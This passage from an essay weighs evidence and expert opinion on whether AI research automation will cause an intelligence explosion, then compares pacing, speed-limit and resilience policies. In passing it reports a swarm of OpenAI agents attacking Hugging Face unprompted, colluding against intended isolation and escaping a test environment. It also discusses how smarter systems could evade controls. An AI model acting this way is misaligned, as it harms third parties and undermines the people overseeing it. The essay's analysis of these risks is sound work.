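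The order of the estimates hints slightly at continuing acceleration. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR reported, and the later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. If the pace had changed once and then held steady, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same as newer models came out. But the first figure is only a lower bound, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so chance could easily explain the rise.

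The estimate also depends on the baseline. Infobae reports METR's concern that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If the company's normal pace was 20 percent higher, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. METR also thinks its estimate could turn out too low, because automating more research tasks may speed up progress further.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

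The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition.

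Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so the answer depends on details well within the estimate's uncertainty. One is whether progress was slow before October 2025. The policy compares the current rate with the fastest earlier rate, not the average, so if Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than in 2024 and 2025, doubling the rate of those years wouldn't be enough to reach the threshold.

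METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani add that, in METR's view, Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much acceleration was happening.

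METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. It found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do the research by itself. But it objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for substantial acceleration before full automation. Arguments that rely only on OpenAI's unaided tasks have the same gap, since a company could move much faster long before it could do without researchers.

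### Readings that would favour each side

Several of these measurements will probably be repeated, and the two sides expect different results.

| Measurement | Latest reading | Would favour the skeptics | Would favour an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores | About 29 points a year | Stays near 29 or falls back | Passes 40 without faster growth in chips |
| Growth of the best public ECI scores | 14 to 16 points a year | Stays in that range | Other companies speed up as they automate research |
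| Tasks OpenAI's models complete unaided 80 percent of the time | About 15 minutes long | Still under an hour in late 2027 | Several days long |
| Research that Anthropic rates as fully autonomous | None | Stays near zero as Claude leads more of the work | A large share, including the choice of experiments |
| Expert verdicts on open-ended AI studies | Both rejected | Most rejected in a larger trial | Most accepted by judges who don't know who did the work |

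The rows about pace could support a different conclusion from the rows about autonomy. If Anthropic's scores kept accelerating while its models still needed constant direction, Naam would be wrong about the strength of the loop but right about what the models can do alone. If the models became autonomous but the scores kept rising only at the present rate, that would be good evidence for his view that self-improvement can continue without running away.

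More evidence is coming, but some of the tests are becoming less reliable. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis of its progress within weeks of METR's assessment. On 20 November METR published further tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. METR had warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its existing tasks gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours.

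Deliberate slowdowns could make the results even harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. If they do, the scores may flatten even though each hour of research achieves as much as before. Using a slower year as evidence against an explosion will require knowing how many people and chips the companies put into research that year.

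## How common the skeptical view is and how its forecasts have fared

Until better measurements exist, many people rely on expert opinion, and the best evidence of it comes from the surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on two of them, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. All the respondents had recently published at leading AI venues, and they answered separate questions about human-level AI and what would follow it.

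### Belief in an explosion

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some of the researchers how likely they thought it was that the following argument was "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The survey reports the spread of the 299 answers.

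| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81 to 100 percent | 9% |
| 61 to 80 percent | 20% |
| 41 to 60 percent | 24% |
| 21 to 40 percent | 24% |
| 0 to 20 percent | 23% |

More researchers doubted the argument (47 percent) than believed it (29 percent), although the median researcher gave it roughly even odds. The argument as worded doesn't quite describe an intelligence explosion, because it is about technology in general and assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. Someone who thinks AI will never do that much of the research could still accept it.

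Other respondents had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Another group gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and 60 percent within thirty. So the typical researcher doubted a fast takeoff but expected machines to transform the world eventually.

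Researchers' opinions about an intelligence explosion have hardly changed, even though they came to expect human-level AI much sooner. The medians were the same in 2016, except that researchers then put the last figure at 50 percent. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which they gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047.

Many respondents were also both optimistic and seriously worried. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Yet 55 percent of those who answered another question thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

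The dangers that most researchers considered a substantial or extreme concern don't require an intelligence explosion. They include false information such as deepfakes (86 percent), manipulation of public opinion (79 percent) and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 percent).

The published percentages don't show how many researchers both doubted the explosion and feared a catastrophe. If 47 percent thought the explosion argument unlikely and 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, then at least 5 percent of researchers must have done both. If the answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 27 percent. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so someone could count the overlap instead of estimating it.

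### Definitions and dates

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the project. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, only 10 percent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the new survey.

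The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defines this as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

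| Group and date | What would have to be possible | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI meets the institute's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
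| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI meets the institute's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |

I wouldn't put much weight on any single forecast date. Occupations consist of tasks, so a forecast gap of 56 years between automating all tasks and automating all occupations makes little sense. In 2023, researchers asked for the year when human-level AI would reach a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put an even chance 34 years away. Only 7.6 percent said they had previously thought a great deal about the timing.

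In the most recent poll, in October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to help create a better version of itself that could continue the process with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent thought such systems already existed and only 3 percent thought they never would. Like the dates above, these answers are not forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers are much less skeptical about self-improvement than about an explosion.

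### Companies, universities and software firms

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers hold these views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 of the 25 must have done both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

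Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups had professional reasons for their views. One academic said that anybody who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, managers encouraged such discussions, and researchers had seen earlier objections fail. But believers are also more likely to take jobs there, and the companies need to impress investors.

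Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. A single author devised the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model did some of the sorting. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what researchers think and why, but poor evidence of how many hold each view.

Intelligence explosions have also become a more respectable subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among its coauthors. Another is Eric Horvitz, who convened the skeptical AAAI panel in 2008. In 2009 that panel wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The 2026 paper discusses an intelligence explosion as a possibility, though it doesn't predict one.

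Brian Tomasik, a writer and former software engineer, informally compared how sudden a takeoff various people expected with how many years they had worked in commercial software. Those with more experience tended to expect a slower takeoff. This fits Hertling's argument about testing, since people who have shipped software know how long it takes to find out whether a change works.

But Tomasik compared only a few people and judged their views himself. Even in a random sample of ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and his sample was not random. People with long careers are also older, and someone who expects a sudden takeoff may avoid commercial software to work on AI safety. Even if the pattern is real, experience with software that people write may not be a good guide to what happens when machines write it.

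### The record of forecasts

People have been predicting something like a singularity for more than a century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, reasoning from the growth of coal production, predicted that by 2025 at the latest human thought would advance along "a straight line to infinity". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count him as an overlooked forerunner of Kurzweil. Good was also wrong when he guessed that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

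Vinge has done somewhat better. His date of 2023 for the means to create superhuman intelligence looks too early, but his window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, superhuman intelligence will arrive within that window, though that alone wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion produced it.

Skeptics have also made mistakes, usually by expecting too little. Theodore Modis, who argued that growth follows S-curves, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the present US figure at about 92 percent. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that capable software would first require a theory of the mind, though their forecast of no singularity by 2045 is still unresolved.

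Researchers who took no side have also often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023 they expected AI to need more than ten years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without help. If the proof OpenAI announced in 2026 stands, it took three years. They made the same forecast for writing a publishable machine learning paper, and that one has held up better so far, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to get two studies accepted.

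The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a forecast for the end of 2026 that had nearly come true by early May. When its survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 80 percent of software tasks that take people an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at about three hours.

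### Kapor's bet against Kurzweil

In the most carefully specified forecast, Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the winnings go to charity.

The rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the machine and with three people. For the machine to pass, at least two judges must mistake it for a person. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person might therefore fail by chance.

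Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that reading only adds to it. Kurzweil expected a machine to get much of its knowledge by reading. Language models have made Kurzweil's method look far more promising than Kapor thought, although a machine that can learn to converse from text can't necessarily learn every job that way.

The bet is still open, and no machine is known to have taken the full test. The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an easier one in 2025, in which people talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, people picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. I would now rather have Kurzweil's side of the bet, but two hours with a suspicious judge is a much harder test. If he wins, it will show only that a machine can converse like a person, because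 the bet doesn't cover what such a machine would do next.

### Testing the forecast of no explosion

If a skeptic underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance, that is some reason to distrust their judgement, but it doesn't refute their forecast that there will be no intelligence explosion. Someone who in 2015 expected AI to take fifty years to write good software was badly wrong, but could still be right that each improvement in AI research will be harder than the last.

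Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that proposes and tests changes to its own code, including some that make it better at finding further changes. He points out that such results don't by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". To demonstrate that, researchers would have to show that progress kept speeding up after AI took over the work, by more than the extra chips and money could explain.

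The years without an intelligence explosion are only weak evidence for the skeptics, because most believers didn't expect one before AI could do AI research. Suppose a believer gives a 5 percent chance of an explosion in a given year and a skeptic gives half a percent. A year without one then favours the skeptic by a factor of only about 1.05 (99.5 percent divided by 95 percent), and ten such years raise the factor to about 1.6. Years without an explosion will be much stronger evidence once AI does most of the research, because believers will then expect rapid acceleration.

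### History, faith and pride

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly philosophical. In their account, people disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They think science can't settle any of these questions. People answer them based on their beliefs about the whole history of technology, so knowing how a language model works doesn't help much.

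Kurzweil and Modis both fit curves to long stretches of history, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Fisher and Severini think expert surveys can also contain hidden beliefs about history. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning but based his dates on surveys, and about 68 percent of the respondents in one of them came from conferences the pollsters had organised.

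But their conclusion is too strong for the narrower question of AI research. Companies could measure whether software efficiency grows faster than the difficulty of improving it, even if the present estimates are poor. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, before most of the evidence on this existed.

Other critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. Kurzweil invites the comparison. He has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and he answered "Not yet" when someone asked whether God exists. He also hopes that technology will let people live forever. Zorpette made the same comparison when he titled his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue "Waiting for the Rapture".

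The comparison may help explain why the idea attracts people, but a person can hope for eternal life and still be right about the price of computing. A more useful question is whether a believer's claims could turn out false. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf tells people who predict that AI will cause extinction that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Kokotajlo's group does fairly well by that standard because it publishes dates and revises them when they look wrong, while someone who says only that a singularity is inevitable, without giving a date, does badly.

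Believers in turn suspect skeptics of professional pride. Alan Turing similarly suggested in 1950 that intellectuals were especially likely to believe in human superiority because they valued thinking more than other people did. An engineer who has spent thirty years mastering a difficult craft may not want to hear that a machine will soon do it better. Tomasik's comparison is as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that people become more cautious with experience.

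Such motives can't show who is right. People on both sides have something to gain from their view, so if a motive were enough to refute a claim, the prediction of an intelligence explosion and its denial would both be false, which is impossible. Naam's 2014 calculation contained a mistake whether or not he made it out of pride, and anyone can find it by checking the arithmetic.

People's motives matter more when nobody can check their reasons. A survey answer rests only on the respondent's word, so it helps to know whether the respondent needs to please investors or academic colleagues. The same caution applies to the parts of Anthropic's account of its own acceleration that only METR could check, because the company has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

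## What skeptics and believers would do about AI

Anthropic's commercial interest also makes critics suspicious of its policy advice. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe the company wanted to slow down when it raised the idea in June 2026. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the whole industry to slow down, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. But advice can be good even if the adviser profits from it. A more useful question is which parts of the advice depend on an intelligence explosion, because someone who doubts the explosion could still accept the rest.

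### The case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

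The signatories reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody knows how much this would speed up progress. Competition also discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. If automated research made progress explosive, people would have little time to invent a way of slowing it, so they would need the tools beforehand. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "The world is locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion."

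A person can support the letter without agreeing with Gao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi points out that people could sign the letter even if they thought there was too little evidence to slow down now. Ege Erdil is a skeptic who puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, but that is ample reason to want a working way to slow AI development, provided that preparing it requires few resources and commits nobody to using it.

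In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

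Only the first reason depends on AI improving itself. The second depends on there being more capable agents with the same faults, and steady progress would also produce those, though perhaps later.

He wants researchers to use the extra time to learn how to control dangerous models. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him, because studying the models of that time for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

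Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with almost the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries, including China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, finds this promise credible because Anthropic must spend money and give up secrecy to keep it, but notes that the other two steps would also bind its competitors. It adds that in most industries, rivals who agreed on how fast to improve their products would be considered a cartel.

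### A speed limit

By November, Amodei wanted a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

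This proposal is the most specific to an intelligence explosion, since it slows the loop itself. Suppose automated researchers could build a new generation every three months. A mandatory 90-day wait before work began on the next generation would cut the pace from four generations a year to two, while a 14-day wait would leave three or four. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. The rule also limits only how often a better model joins the research and doesn't limit the size of each improvement. Its main benefit is giving people two or three months to find a new model's faults before it can pass them on to the next one.

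Enforcing such a limit would be hard, especially abroad. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which exempted underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles. But satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, so a limit is more practical within one country than between rival countries.

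Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The law Amodei proposed two months later could provide those penalties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the law would burden new companies far more than rich ones like Anthropic. That is a real drawback, though a law could reduce it by applying only to companies that train the most capable models.

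People also haven't agreed on exactly what to slow. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means". He thinks that until somebody defines it, opponents will attack measures nobody wants and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning defences and institutions that limit harm whoever has the technology, rather than into restricting who may have it. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restrictions on the model will either obstruct honest customers or fail to stop fraud. An email provider can scan messages as they arrive, and this works no matter which model wrote them.

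They also expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as powerful models get cheaper to build. Governments would have to watch more and more people. Society would also depend on the few companies still allowed to build such models, so a fault in one company's model could affect everyone at once. They think drastic restrictions would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

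The slow diffusion they expect would leave time to build defences, but how much time people need depends on the kind of attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but making and distributing a new vaccine takes months. Someone who shares Smith's fear of engineered viruses therefore has a reason to restrict access to some models, even if AI never improves itself.

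*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply on behalf of the AI 2027 team, rejects, among other claims, the idea that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them (training them to behave as people intend). This disagreement does depend on how capable AI becomes. Outside controls can protect people from a system that sometimes makes mistakes, but a system much smarter than the people who designed the controls may find a way around them.

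Il Foglio recommends a more limited response to the July attack: certified containment for test environments, only the necessary access for agents, rapid incident reports, and full civil liability for companies that release models negligently. It doubts that stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. These measures would probably do more about that particular failure than slower training. Amodei can answer that similar incidents have happened at several companies, including his own, so they evidently hadn't taken such precautions in time.

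The two approaches can also support each other. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that in July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted pacing so that society had time "to harden around these new capability levels". Whether hardening, which is much the same as resilience, needs slower AI or only more work on defences depends on how fast the defences can improve.

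### Many competing AIs

Naam's policy view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Amodei's. In a 2026 talk to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, he argued for safety across a system of many competing AIs. That argument extends the point about spam filters he made to Dvorsky in 2014.

Having several different AIs check every important action might work if their mistakes are independent. If five AIs each catch 80 percent of harmful actions, for example, all five will miss only about one in 3,000. But if they learned from similar data and share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of harmful actions, at least one in 20 will get through, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't help.

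The July attack suggests that having many AIs offers no protection unless they have different goals and fail in different ways. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They all came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show that competing companies' systems would also cooperate.

Naam's approach depends on his forecast more than email filtering does. If several companies stay close, their systems can check one another. If one company automates its research and gets years ahead, everyone else's systems may be too weak to detect what its models are doing. A believer would therefore first want to keep the leaders from pulling away, which a speed limit might do.

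### What a delay would buy

In his November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Smith argues that slowing AI development is a poor answer to an intelligence explosion. If AI can explode after reaching some threshold, he reasons, it will reach that threshold sooner or later. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe one is possible. He quotes Vinge's argument that automation brings such large advantages that laws against it only ensure "that someone else will get them first".

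The dates are about right. Halving the pace doubles the time that remains, so the delay equals the time people would otherwise have had. Pacing therefore adds the least time when the explosion is closest. To gain five years on an explosion two years away, companies would have to work at less than a third of their present pace.

But Smith puts too much weight on the length of the delay. Suppose researchers need three years to find a reliable way of checking whether an automated researcher has the goals its developers intended. They would finish before an explosion in 2030 but not before one in 2028. If they need ten years, a two-year delay makes little difference. Smith expects safety research to fall hopelessly behind once an explosion starts, which is a good reason to do as much of it as possible beforehand.

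He also treats the explosion as a single event that nobody can influence after it begins. If it instead takes a series of training runs in large data centres, as the economic models assume, a government could require a wait after each run. These waits would be useless if the explosion took an afternoon, but they could matter a great deal if it took two years.

Smith's objection is stronger when applied to rivals. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only US companies slowed down, an extra year or two would use up the whole lead. Amodei therefore wants the US to restrict China's access to advanced chips while it seeks an agreement. The New Indian Express points out the tension in asking the US to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. Neither government has been encouraging. Alberto reports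 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

Expecting an intelligence explosion could make governments more or less willing to cooperate. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race in which the outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. An explosion would raise the advantage of winning and the harm from losing control. A government that believes mostly in the prize will race harder, while one that also believes in the danger may prefer to stop if it can trust its rival.

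By Smith's reasoning, pacing AI development works best if there is no intelligence explosion, though people mostly call for it because they fear one. Slowing steady progress could also give governments more time to prepare for job losses and growing dependence on AI.

It is less clear how much a slowdown would help with those gradual dangers. Rodriguez (2026) stresses in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that businesses could keep finding uses for existing models even if companies stopped building stronger ones. Limits on training would therefore not protect jobs that today's models can replace. They would delay only the job losses that require better models, and they would also delay those models' medical and economic benefits.

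### What both sides would support

In November 2025, members of both camps set out what they agreed about in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Their co-authors included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI 2027 team. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

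Skeptics and believers agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They thought current systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions by themselves. They wanted independent auditors to examine models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies were doing. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders could use it as well as attackers.

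Perhaps most surprisingly, Narayanan and Kapoor joined the others in warning that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, even though they expect a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion. Skeptics have good reason to want figures on the pace of progress published, because the figures will either support their view or show that they were wrong, which they would need to know.

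The group no longer shares all of its forecasts. In 2025 everyone in it thought AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and others now think something similar could well arrive before 2028. The recommendations have held up better because none of them depended on when such AI would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor had also conceded that if people built and deployed such AI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

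The table shows where support for the main measures comes from.

| Measure | Who supports it | Does the support depend on expecting an explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Amodei; both camps in Kapoor and colleagues | No |
| Incident reporting | Amodei; both camps in Kapoor and colleagues; Il Foglio | No |
| Security | Amodei; the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*; Il Foglio | Partly, since a stolen model is more dangerous if it can quickly improve itself |
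| Limits on training | Amodei and the AI Futures Project; Smith doubts they could prevent an explosion | Mostly, though agents that escape control are another reason |
| Labor policy | Amodei's June 2026 proposals; Thorstad, on sharing exceptional profits | No, but the best kind of policy depends on the speed |

*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) lists wage insurance, tax credits for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support among Amodei's proposals. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes one that pays less. If it covers half the gap, a person who goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000 receives $10,000. Wage insurance suits slow change, when there are other jobs to take. If machines took over most work within a few years, many people would find no new job, so wage insurance wouldn't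 help them and income support would matter much more.

Some skeptics would accept a narrow limit even on training. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional supports laws to keep people in control, and fears only that campaigners will turn support for them into hostility toward any use of AI to improve AI, a longstanding practice. Such a limit would allow Amodei's rule against a model building its successor with no human involvement, but probably not his 60-to-90-day wait, which would also slow research that people still direct.

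Having someone approve each step is not enough to keep people in control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after AI takes over much of the work, and that they have reliable tools to detect agents misusing the company's computing power. It also acknowledges that there is no settled definition of meaningful human approval. A manager who approves a thousand experiments a day without being able to follow them might satisfy the law but have little control over the work.
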